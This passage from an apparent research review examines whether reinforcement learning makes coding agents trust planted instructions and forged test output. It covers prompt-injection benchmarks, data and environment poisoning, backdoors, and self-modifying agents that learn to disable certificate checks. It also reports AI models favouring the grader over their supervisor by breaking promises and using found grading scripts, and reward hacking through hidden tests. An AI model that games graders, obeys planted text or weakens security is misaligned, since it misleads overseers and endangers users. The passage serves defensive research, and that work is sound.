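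In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) measured such erosion in search agents. They started from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. They trained each model with both PPO and GRPO, once with a local copy of Wikipedia and once with live web search, for a total of 16 runs. The training questions were harmless, and the reward depended on matching the correct answer and using the right format.

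They then gave the models harmful requests from four public collections. A judge model scored the refusals, the answers and each search query for safety. Without further manipulation, the reinforcement-trained models refused about as strongly as the models they started from, with scores of around 92% for Qwen and 97% for Llama. Many turned a harmful request into a harmless search, for example about the legal consequences of a crime.

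This behaviour broke down when a simple trigger made the model search before it could refuse. The reinforcement-trained models then sent a series of harmful queries, each for a different step of the crime, while the instruction-tuned models more often searched safely and stopped. Query safety was up to 68.6% lower for Qwen and 69.6% lower for Llama than in their instruction-tuned versions. Over 200 training steps, the models became more accurate on harmless questions, but their queries under the trigger became less safe, more so with GRPO than with PPO.

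Yang, Padarha and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which favours queries that closely repeat the question because they tend to find the answer. Training therefore strengthens the habit of repeating any request. They also found a direction in the models' internal activations that separates harmful from harmless queries. By the end of training, the activations lay about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end as in the instruction-tuned models. Adding a penalty for movement in that direction restored the original level of safety with little loss of accuracy. The damage therefore came from something the reward left out, and reinforcement learning with a better reward avoided it.

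The attacker in this study is a malicious user and the search results are genuine, so the study gives no direct evidence on hostile tool output. Its authors say they do not know whether the effect extends to code execution. Each of the 16 configurations had only one training run, although the results all agree. The study makes it more credible that practice on harmless tasks could weaken a coding agent's resistance to planted instructions without teaching it anything about test output. If so, the weakness should appear in every channel, including documents.

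Supervised training on harmless tasks can do similar damage. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), fine-tuning on successful examples of web and coding tasks made models more capable, but it also made them more willing to carry out harmful requests.

### Siding with the grader

For *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) had access to a series of checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities. Outside researchers rarely get such checkpoints for commercial models. The run included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the released model.

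The researchers wanted to know whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes the grader rewards. The two usually coincide, so they fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents in which the two conflict. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

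| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 points. In 14 other coding evaluations, where the documents described preferences about programming style, the models also became more likely to follow the grader over the run. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the models' choices changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not simply become better at absorbing documents.

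A model that treats a pass message as its goal could stop when it sees a forged one, even if it suspects that the code is wrong. A planted file could have a similar effect. In one published transcript, a checkpoint added irrelevant code to its answer because a grading script it had found in the sandbox checked for that code. Anyone who can write to a project could add such a script. The researchers chose the transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

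The main experiment by Højmark and colleagues does not show whether attackers could exploit this tendency through observations, because the models learned about the grader from fine-tuning. The researchers chose fine-tuning partly because a model might disbelieve the same information in its prompt or recognise it as a test. GPT-5.5 did treat one conflict between the user's request and a grader described in the prompt as a test, and it followed the user. But a late o3 checkpoint gave an even number to a user who had asked for an odd one, because metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

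### The public competition

The large comparisons of finished models show no tendency for the most heavily trained models to be among the easiest to hijack. We would expect that tendency if reinforcement learning alone made agents vulnerable.

In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues organised, the share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the conversation so far and knew which action the agent had to take. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order, and most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, so differences in how much attention attackers gave each model probably do not explain the spread.

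General capability does not explain the differences in attack success rates either. Those rates correlated only weakly with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions (−0.31, not statistically significant with 13 models). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on that test, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time. The organisers conclude that the model family and its training recipe matter more.

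The 17-fold spread is weaker evidence against the causal claim than it may seem, because reinforcement learning is part of how these models were trained. Developers do not publish enough detail to show how much of it each model received, on which tasks, and with what safety training alongside. The spread rules out the claim that any model with extensive reinforcement learning is easy to attack, but Claude Opus 4.5 might have been even more robust without reinforcement learning on code.

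The results by type of agent also fit poorly with the causal claim. Attacks succeeded in 2.51% of attempts on coding agents, 3.13% on agents that operate a graphical interface and 4.82% on agents with other tools. Coding agents presumably had the most practice with execution feedback, yet their rate was the lowest. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, may resemble the models' safety training. The attackers wrote in places such as code comments, configuration files and pull requests, so these figures are weak evidence about attacks through test output.

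The organisers later reran a selection of successful attacks on all the original models and two others. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Of the selected attacks, 30% worked on Kimi K2 with extended reasoning and 35% worked without it. Extended reasoning, which is largely a product of reinforcement learning, seems to have helped slightly here, though this is a single model.

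### INFUSE

Terminal work is closer to the question. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 long terminal tasks, such as debugging and deployment, with 56 kinds of attack that planted instructions in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. Every model ran in mini-swe-agent, the agent program that Fu and colleagues also used. Over 26,220 runs without added defences, the average attack success rate was 19.6%, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% across models.

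| OpenAI model | Attack success rate | User's tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 92.5% |

GPT-4o-mini, which predates OpenAI's reasoning models, was the most vulnerable of the five models. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 completed the same share of tasks, but attacks succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5. A separate automatic check for traces of the attack found a smaller difference, 25.8% for GPT-5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as prerequisites and carried them out alongside the requested work, and it completed 94.3% of the users' tasks under attack. The lowest figure in the benchmark, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because a spending limit cut many of its runs short.

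Nguyen and colleagues also found that models with longer normal runs tended to have higher attack success rates (*r* ≈ 0.50). Du and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can lengthen runs considerably, which would give an agent more chances to read hostile content. But within any one model, longer runs were no more likely to end in a successful attack, so greater exposure is probably not the main reason.

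Results on current models further weaken the simple claim that reinforcement learning causes the vulnerability. Frontier developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, yet Guo and colleagues' fixed text almost never worked on coding tasks against Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6. Trained attackers do far better against a GPT-5.6 model, so the fixed-text result shows only resistance to a familiar attack. Reinforcement learning may even have produced some of that resistance. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), rewarding GPT-5-Mini for prioritizing the right instructions made it more robust to prompt injection. Training on clean coding tasks also doesn't necessarily make a model's code less secure. In the control run of *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), the share of insecure code stayed at 2%.

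### Other causes that could produce the same behaviour

Pretraining alone may explain much of the agents' vulnerability. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking partly by how a text sounds, a habit they could have learned from ordinary prose and conversations. Models could likewise have learned from human writing about programming to believe error messages.

Instruction tuning trains a model to follow instructions in its prompt, and an agent's prompt contains observations as well as the user's words. Lv and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model, which handled redirection fairly well before they trained it in their sandbox.

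A more capable model may recognise an attack more quickly, but it is also better at carrying one out. GPT-3.5-Turbo's modest attack success rate in INFUSE is probably due in part to its low capability, since an agent that completes 17.5% of its user's tasks will also fail at many of the attacker's. Reinforcement learning raises capability, so a comparison of an agent before and after training could find more successful attacks even if the agent's trust in its observations had not changed.

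The harness, the program around the model, probably also affects how often attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 cases in which an attack had worked in mini-swe-agent and repeated them in Claude Code or Codex with the same model, task and attack. Only 22.4% succeeded again. Part of this drop is unrelated to the harness, because an attack that worked once will not work every time, even under identical conditions. Some models also struggled in the new harnesses. GPT-4o-mini completed only 20.5% of users' tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex. However, Fu and colleagues also measured lower attack success rates in the commercial products, without selecting attacks that had already worked.

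### An experiment that would decide

The studies so far make it plausible that reinforcement learning contributes to the problem, but none of them separates its effect from these other causes in a coding agent. To do so, researchers could give one base model a short supervised training stage so that it can use the tools, then train copies of it on the same coding tasks in the same harness.

| Version | Further training | Test output during training |
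|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None |
| Imitation | Supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by the honest-feedback version | Accurate |
| No feedback | Reinforcement learning, without running code | None |
| Honest feedback | Reinforcement learning | Accurate |
| Partly dishonest feedback | Reinforcement learning | False in 20% of test runs |

In all three reinforcement learning versions, the reward would come from hidden tests that nobody tampers with. The version with dishonest feedback would also need a reliable way to discover the truth, such as calling the function directly, or too few of its attempts would succeed for GRPO to learn from. Training should not include planted instructions in any version, because the experiment would then be testing a defence.

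To compare models of equal skill, the researchers would save checkpoints throughout each training run and choose trained versions that solve the same share of new tasks when given feedback that has not been tampered with. The starting version will be weaker, so the attacker's goals should be simple enough for it to carry out too. To check whether each version can perform the action the attacker wants, the researchers would have the user request it directly.

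**Matching text.** Each planted instruction should appear word for word in a document, a log, test output and a service reply, and the analysis should count only trials in which the agent read it. This is necessary because robustness can depend on the channel. In *TRACER* (2026), attacks in follow-up messages succeeded 18% of the time against a model trained to resist them there, but the same attacks succeeded 53% of the time when they arrived as retrieved documents. The experiment should also vary the wording across instructions and whether the agent has a legitimate way to finish, as in the earlier design for separating trust from relevance.

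The agents should also receive forged test results, in formats that did not occur in training, that report passes for wrong patches and failures for correct ones. Including genuine reports and legitimate requests in the same channels would show whether an agent resists attacks only by ignoring everything it receives there.

For planted instructions, the central quantity is the change in the gap between channels:

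effect = (*T*₁ − *D*₁) − (*T*₀ − *D*₀)

where *T* is the attack success rate in test output, *D* is the rate in a document, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the honest-feedback version and the starting version. Suppose the starting version follows 20% of the instructions in test output and 10% of those in documents. If training raises these rates to 50% and 40%, the effect is zero, because the agent has become more compliant everywhere. If they become 50% and 10%, the effect is 30 points, and the extra compliance is specific to test output.

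| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Trust learned from honest feedback | The gap between channels and the adoption of false results grow with honest feedback, but much less with no feedback or partly dishonest feedback |
| Erosion of earlier training | All reinforcement learning versions follow more planted instructions in every channel |
| Rewards for finishing at any price | The extra successes mostly disappear when the agent has a legitimate way to finish |
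| Pretraining or instruction tuning | The starting version already has the full gap |
| The harness | Changing the agent program alters the gap more than changing the version does |

If the imitation version becomes as trusting as the version it copies, then training on honest examples causes the trust, whether or not that training uses reinforcement learning.

Such an experiment needs more trials than most of the studies in this field. Distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 15% one requires about 680 independent trials per condition, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing two such gaps requires more. Fu and colleagues had 45 trials for each model and channel, which was enough only because their differences were very large. Each version would also need several training runs, as in Su and colleagues' work, because a single run may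 be unusual.

Without any new training, a commercial developer could run Fu and colleagues' comparison of document, log and reply on checkpoints it has already saved. OpenAI has such a series for o3. The developer could not separate the effect of honest feedback from the effects of everything else that changed during the run, but it could see whether the gap between channels grew.

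## When the feedback is corrupted during training

If an attacker forges a test result for a deployed agent, the harm is usually limited to that task. A result forged during training changes the model's weights, so the agent carries the error into later tasks, even those where the feedback is accurate. A fault in the training environment, such as a test that passes incorrect programs, can do the same without an attacker.

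### False observations with a true reward

Corruption in training can affect the agent's observations, how its attempts are scored, or both. If only the observations are false, the agent can still learn from an accurate reward to disregard them, but only where relying on them lowers its score.

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* describes an attack in which the backdoor behavior raises the model's score. The attacker runs an outside service and slips examples into the supervised fine-tuning data that teach the model to send its questions there. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so at most 0.2% of the time. Reinforcement learning then used clean tasks and a true reward, but the service returned correct answers, so attempts that called it scored higher. By the end, the models called it on 40% to 98% of training tasks and 13% to 30% of unfamiliar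 questions. In one run, Qwen3-8B made no calls for the first 144 training steps but called the service almost every time by step 300, so an early check would have missed the backdoor.

The service could also add attacker-chosen text to its correct answers. Qwen3-8B copied this text into its own replies, so training reinforced it even though tool output itself is masked from the update. Its mentions of one 3D printer brand rose from 7% to 68% on new questions, even when it did not call the service. When the added text was insecure code, the share of insecure code on new prompts rose from 6% to 72%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement but still learned to call the service. With fewer poisoned examples in fine-tuning, the same reinforcement learning did not amplify the habit of calling the service, so the attack also depends on the earlier poisoning.

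### The corrupt-reward MDP

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave the case of a false score a mathematical form. A corrupt-reward MDP is an ordinary Markov decision process with a true reward *Ṙ*(*s*) for each state, between 0 and 1, and a corruption function *C* that can differ from state to state. The agent observes only

*R̂*(*s*) = *C*ₛ(*Ṙ*(*s*))

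The agent sees the true state, unlike in an SA-MDP, but the reward it sees may be false. The performance measure is regret, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the policy that earns the most.

The main result is a no-free-lunch theorem. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image in which the true reward is 1 − *Ṙ*(*s*) and the corruption function undoes the reversal. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so more training cannot help it tell them apart. It therefore behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. For example, a policy that earns a true reward of 90 over 100 steps in one world earns 10 in the other.

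An agent can still perform badly when the corruption is limited. Everitt and colleagues assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that many states offer a high reward. In some problems that meet these assumptions, an agent's average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. This holds even for an agent that knows its rewards may be corrupt and tries to maximise the true reward, because it settles on the state that looks best on the evidence, and that state may be corrupt.

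The difficulty is that the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so a corrupt state that reports a high reward never faces a second opinion. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn the reward of one state while in another. Suppose that at most *q* states give corrupt reports. The agent can learn the whole true reward function if, for every state, it can observe the reward

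- from at least one state that it knows to be safe, or
- from more than 2*q* states, so that a majority vote must be right.

Its average regret then falls to zero over time. If at most one grader can be corrupt, for example, three graders are enough.

For a coding agent, the safe observer could be a test machine that neither the agent nor the environment's author can alter. The majority vote works only if corruption depends on where the report comes from, not on what is being scored, because three machines running the same faulty test will all report the same wrong score.

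### Coding agents selected on poisoned benchmarks

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (September 2026) tested how a corrupted score affects coding agents that rewrite themselves. Such an agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks, reviews the records, and edits its own tools or standing instructions. The scores help determine which version the next round builds on. The attacker controls only the benchmark.

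The poisoned benchmark had five Python tasks that involved fetching data over HTTPS. Normally a program checks the server's certificate to confirm that it has reached the real site. The test servers used self-signed certificates that fail this check, so a program could pass the tests only by switching the check off. The results were accurate for those servers but misleading about how good the code would be anywhere else.

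Roesner and Kohno then gave the evolved agents ten neutral tasks that involved fetching data from ordinary public sites with valid certificates. They gave each task three times, and the table shows how many of the 30 solutions in each run switched off the check.

| Self-modifying agent | Model | After the poisoned benchmark | After a clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
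| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | Not tested |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | Not tested |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

The contaminated agents also switched off the check in tasks that were mainly about something else, such as installing a package or looking up a city's coordinates. They did so in 10 to 15 of 15 solutions. They still solved the tasks, so testing whether the code worked would not have exposed the problem.

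In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a committee of language models reviews every change. With Qwen3.5-397B, all three reviewers endorsed disabling the check. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent itself called the rule a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it, but the rule remained because it passed the benchmark.

Further rounds on a clean version of the benchmark left the vulnerability in 28 to 30 of 30 solutions, and rounds on a general security benchmark left it in 27 to 30. Neither gave the agents a strong incentive to drop the rule. A benchmark written to penalise this specific flaw reduced the count to 8 in the Darwin Gödel Machine and to 0 in the other two, but a defender would need to know what the poison was before writing one.

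The models' weights never changed in this study, so the results are evidence about selection on a bad score, not about gradient updates. The contamination was in the agents' prompts and tools, where a developer can at least read it. A researcher also had to change the Darwin Gödel Machine's prompt, because the original discourages improvements that fit only one benchmark. Every task in the benchmark was poisoned, and a few poisoned tasks among hundreds of ordinary ones might have had no effect. Several other vulnerabilities tested by Roesner and Kohno transferred poorly or not at all.

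### Backdoors from a small share of poisoned records

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors by poisoning the environment in which a strong agent collected rollouts, the step-by-step records of its attempts at tasks. The strong agent obeyed a planted instruction in a tool's reply or a web page and leaked user data. A smaller agent was then trained on these rollouts by supervised fine-tuning.

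When 5% of the records in a customer service benchmark were poisoned, the smaller agent leaked data in 100% of tasks that contained the instruction. In a web browsing benchmark with 2.3% of the records poisoned, the rate was 92%. Without this training, the same instruction had worked 17% of the time in the customer service benchmark and 41% in the web browsing one. When Boisvert and colleagues inserted poisoned records directly, 40 records had no effect, but the success rate jumped from 1% with 80 records to 97% with 100.

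Further training one backdoored agent with GRPO on 200 clean tasks raised its task completion rate from 35.4% to 45.3% but barely changed the attack success rate, which went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The backdoor's cue never appeared in the clean tasks, so the reward never penalised the behaviour it triggers.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor during reinforcement learning. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned prompts, about 2% of the training set, without changing the program that checks answers. A model could earn the reward on these prompts only by also complying with a harmful request. After training on code generation, five small models gave harmful responses to 63% to 76% of requests that contained the backdoor's trigger, compared with 11% to 26% after clean training. Their coding scores were within one point of the cleanly trained models' scores.

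Poisoning the attempts directly is harder in ordinary GRPO, because the model being trained generates them. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that GRPO also has no human preference labels to corrupt. Attackers can poison attempts directly when outside participants generate some of them, as in the decentralised training that *Hail to the Thief* (2025) examines.

### Reward hacking

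Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task. Everitt and colleagues describe this as an agent finding a corrupt state and preferring it. Their example is a boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points while losing every race. Nobody planted the fault, but training reinforced the agent's use of it just as it would have reinforced an attacker's goal.

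Roesner and Kohno discovered by accident that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had used the hidden tests and reference solutions for their benchmark tasks in some preliminary runs. The model had found them in the project's version history, which Roesner and Kohno removed before the main experiments.

GRPO can strongly reinforce even a rare hack. Suppose a task is too hard for the model, and one of eight attempts passes by cheating. That attempt gets an advantage of 2.65, and each honest failure gets −0.38. If all eight attempts had failed honestly, the model would have learned nothing from them.

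*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) scores each program twice to measure how much of the training reward is false. A leaky evaluator supplies the reward, and a strict one is used only for auditing. A growing gap between the two pass rates means the agent is learning to exploit the leaky evaluator's faults. Training a model's values first may not prevent this. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), character training did not stop gpt-oss-20b from learning to hack when its coding environments rewarded hacking.

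Faults that let an agent pass a task without solving it are common. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, told three frontier models to look for ways to pass 1,860 terminal tasks without solving them. They found confirmed hacks in 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0. In one task, a script was supposed to report the health of several disks, and an agent passed by guessing each disk's health from its file name. Agents would probably cheat on fewer tasks if they weren't asked to.

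### Hardening the verifier

Zeng and colleagues also built a system that automatically repairs verifiers, the programs that award the score. It first moves the verifier into a separate sandbox and copies over only the files the agent was supposed to produce, so the agent can no longer edit the tests. One model then reads the verifier's source code and tries to cheat, and a second model patches any fault the first exploits. The system accepts a patch only if known honest solutions still pass, a fresh agent can still solve the task honestly, and a reviewer finds that the patch preserves the task. The cycle repeats up to 15 times.

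A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did this work on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. The table shows how Claude Opus 5 then performed, as a percentage of attempts.

| | Original | Separate sandbox only | After all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts that passed | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Successful hacks, no hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Successful hacks, given known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
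| Successful hacks, given the verifier's source | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Without the checks on patches, the hack rate for an attacker with the source fell further, to 57.5%, but only 71.2% of honest attempts passed. Such a verifier would also corrupt the reward, by penalizing correct work.

The last row of the table is the main reason for caution. A model in training does not normally see the verifier's source code, but it can find the verifier's faults by trial and error over thousands of scored attempts. Its hacking rate could therefore end up well above 12.1%. Zeng and colleagues did not train a model on the repaired environments, so the effect of the repairs on reinforcement learning is unknown.

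### Third-party training environments

When a developer trains an agent in someone else's environment, the environment's author controls the observations and often the reward. The clearest precaution is for the developer to score the final code with its own tests, on a machine that the environment cannot reach. If the tests are sound, this provides the safe observer in Everitt and colleagues' condition. It would also have helped against the poisoned certificate benchmark if the developer's tests had covered security.

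*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a simulator's developer can plant a backdoor without changing or even seeing the reward. If the agent sees the cue but does not take the attacker's chosen action, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones, which usually lowers its score. The agent learns that the chosen action is the best response to the cue. The method worked in Atari games and simulated robots, and a backdoor carried over to a real robot. A coding environment could in principle do something similar by making commands fail, but nobody appears to have tested this on a language model.

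Developers should therefore also restrict what an environment can do. The attack with the outside service needed a network connection throughout training, so blocking the network or replaying recorded replies would have stopped it. If training needs a live connection, developers can log every outside address the agent contacts. They should look specifically for unusual tool calls, because a general-purpose language-model auditor in that study was right about only one of the 22 records it flagged.

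Good scores on the intended task are not evidence that an environment is clean, because poisoned agents often did as well as clean ones or improved during training. A better test is to run the model on unrelated tasks before and after training, and to check both whether it solves them and how. If this reveals a problem, the safest response is to return to a checkpoint from before the suspect environment was added, because further training on clean tasks left the contamination almost intact in both studies that tried it.

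## Training with unreliable tools

A developer can deliberately insert false tool results during training, as long as the training score stays accurate. Attempts in which the agent believes every observation then fail more often than attempts in which it checks, so training makes checking more likely. This is the simplest remedy for trust learned from accurate feedback, and it would help even without attackers, because real tools break. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with a tool fault ended with the agent silently making something up, typically after accepting faulty data without noticing.

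When training an agent with tools, developers vary the text it reads. The idea comes from robotics, where researchers call it domain randomisation. A robot trained in a simulator with one fixed level of friction may fail on a real floor, so the simulator varies friction, textures and sensor noise between attempts, in the hope that the real world falls within the range.

### A training recipe

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, May 2026) describes a complete procedure for training agents in simulated environments where they talk to a user and call tools.

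1. The agent attempts each task 64 times, at first with clear instructions and working tools.
2. A second language model then disturbs some of the attempts. It makes the user's requests vague, contradictory or padded, or it alters a random subset of the tool results. An altered result may become an error message, lose its ending, contain wrong information or fill up with irrelevant detail.
3. The training system compares success rates on clean and disturbed attempts at the same tasks. When the gap for one kind of noise falls below five percentage points, the system adds more of that noise and makes it harder. At most half of all attempts are noisy.
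4. The reward still depends on completing the original task, which the noise must leave solvable.

Chen and colleagues compute advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts. Suppose three of four clean attempts succeed, but only one of four noisy ones does. If all eight attempts were in one group, every success would have an advantage of 1 and every failure −1. With separate groups, the noisy success has an advantage of 1.73 and each clean success 0.58, so training gives more weight to the attempt that succeeded despite the noise.

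When an altered tool result makes the original answer unreachable, the reward has to change. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses the reward by type of alteration. If the alteration only buries the tool's output in log text or changes its format, a program compares the agent's tool call and answer with the correct ones. If it replaces the output with an error or wrong content, a judge model is told which kind of fault was inserted and rewards the agent for recognising it. Xu, Li and colleagues have not measured how often the judge agrees with people.

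After GRPO training on these tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 36.5% to 50.7% in the benchmark category that Xu and colleagues associate with faulty tool output. A 14-billion-parameter model improved only from 68.6% to 70.4%. Neither model improved on tasks with many rounds, which is a serious limitation for coding agents.

*AgentPerturb* (2026) corrupted four input channels in three ways and found that agents' sensitivity depended more on which channel was corrupted than on the type of corruption. The study covers only two benchmarks and one agent program, but it suggests that training should corrupt every channel the agent will read, rather than insert many kinds of error into one.

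### Errors the agent has not practised

*AgentRobustBench* tests whether training on some kinds of error helps agents handle others. It contains 199 short tasks that require a correct tool call, and 22 types of perturbation in four groups.

| Group | Types | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | Typos or paraphrases in the request; paraphrased tool descriptions |
| Action | 6 | An extra tool with the same name or a similar function |
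| Reward | 6 | Misleading tool names, costs and response times |
| Transition | 6 | An error, such as a timeout, in reply to the first tool call |

"Reward perturbations" change the text an agent reads when it chooses a tool. The name is confusing because they don't change the training score. Someone who publishes a malicious tool could alter the same text. Across 21 models, reward perturbations lowered accuracy by roughly 40 points. Transition errors lowered it by roughly 30 points, and observation perturbations by less than five. Larger models did not reliably do better.

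The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, rewarding correct tool names and parameters. After training on clean examples, the model was correct on 18.8% of tasks with reward perturbations. Training on observation and action perturbations raised this to 23.0%, and a training set of the same size that also included reward perturbations raised it to 30.3%. Only about a third of the improvement therefore came without training on reward perturbations, and an attacker has no reason to use only the kinds of error that a developer included in training.

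The table compares four versions of the model. The last one trained on observation, action and reward perturbations, but never on transition errors.

| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | No perturbation | Reward perturbations | Transition errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.8% | 16.2% | 37.1% |
| Imitation of clean examples | 59.8% | 15.5% | 2.1% |
| GRPO on clean examples | 63.8% | 18.8% | 32.3% |
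| GRPO on perturbed examples | 64.3% | 31.2% | 41.2% |

Training the model with GRPO on clean examples made it slightly worse at recovering from a tool error, although it improved elsewhere. Two other small models in the benchmark show the same pattern, with recovery scores falling by about four points and one point. This is weak evidence that clean training makes agents more fragile, since the drops are small and no tools ran during training.

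Training on perturbed examples improved recovery from tool errors, even though the examples contained none. The model failed 702 of the tests with transition errors, compared with 808 after clean training. The share of those failures in which it gave up without another tool call fell from 47.0% to 34.2%. But wrong calls rose from 428 to about 460, so the model learned more to keep trying than to diagnose the error. Persistence helps after a timeout, but Fu and colleagues' malicious backend exploited it by making agents repeat a pointless repair.

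Perturbing half of the training examples worked almost as well as perturbing all of them. Across all perturbations, the half-perturbed version scored 46.1%, the fully perturbed version scored 46.3%, and the version trained only on clean examples scored 40.4%.

### Gains with and without noise

Chen and colleagues tested their method on service tasks in six domains, including airline bookings and food delivery. The table gives the average success rate across the domains. The method builds on GSPO, the variant of GRPO that Du and colleagues also used.

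| Training | Qwen3-8B, clean | Qwen3-8B, noisy | Qwen3-32B, clean | Qwen3-32B, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 14.9% | 28.7% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 28.0% | 21.3% | 35.1% | 27.0% |
| GSPO | 28.6% | 22.1% | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| GSPO with noise | 29.9% | 25.9% | 37.7% | 32.1% |

Standard GRPO helps less under noise. It raised the smaller model's success rate by 8.7 points in clean tests but only 6.4 in noisy ones, and the larger model's by about 6.5 and 5.5 points. The gain was smaller under noise in nine of the twelve combinations of model and domain, so the pattern is fairly consistent, though the differences are modest.

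Training with noise raised scores over GSPO alone by four to five points in noisy tests and one to two in clean ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise makes the tasks harder in a useful way, which would explain the clean gains. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same pattern in a much larger model, with 560 billion parameters. Adding noise to training raised the score on one noisy benchmark from 13.3 to 20.5, and on its clean version from 28.6 to 29.3.

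These tests resemble accidental failures more than attacks. The noisy tasks come from *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tuned the instructions for its noise generator to hurt the performance of one reference model, OpenAI's o3, then used the same instructions for every other model. The noise therefore does not adapt to the agent being tested. Its categories also largely match those in the training recipe. The noise includes difficult users as well as unreliable tools, so only part of the improvement is in handling tools.

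The trained agent does not seem to have learned to check earlier results more often. On noisy retail tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model made 11.4 tool calls per task, compared with 13.7 after GSPO alone, and wrote about twice as much text. It may have dropped wasteful calls and kept useful ones, but Chen and colleagues did not measure how many calls verified an earlier result.

### How much failure training can absorb

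Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) varied the rate of random tool failures during training in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*. Their 3-billion-parameter agent planned trips with six search tools, and each call had a fixed probability of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. They then tested the agent with working tools. Failure rates up to 5% made little difference. At 10%, training was slower and less stable, and the agent's success rate was clearly lower.

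A 10% failure rate per call affects far more than 10% of attempts. The successful examples that Wu and colleagues collected from a stronger model used 9.2 tool calls on average. With that many calls, about 38% of attempts would meet at least one failure at a rate of 5%, and about 62% at a rate of 10%. Fewer attempts succeed as a result, so the training algorithm has fewer successes to reinforce. Coding agents often make many more calls, so the failure rate they can tolerate in training could be lower, although they also have more chances to retry.

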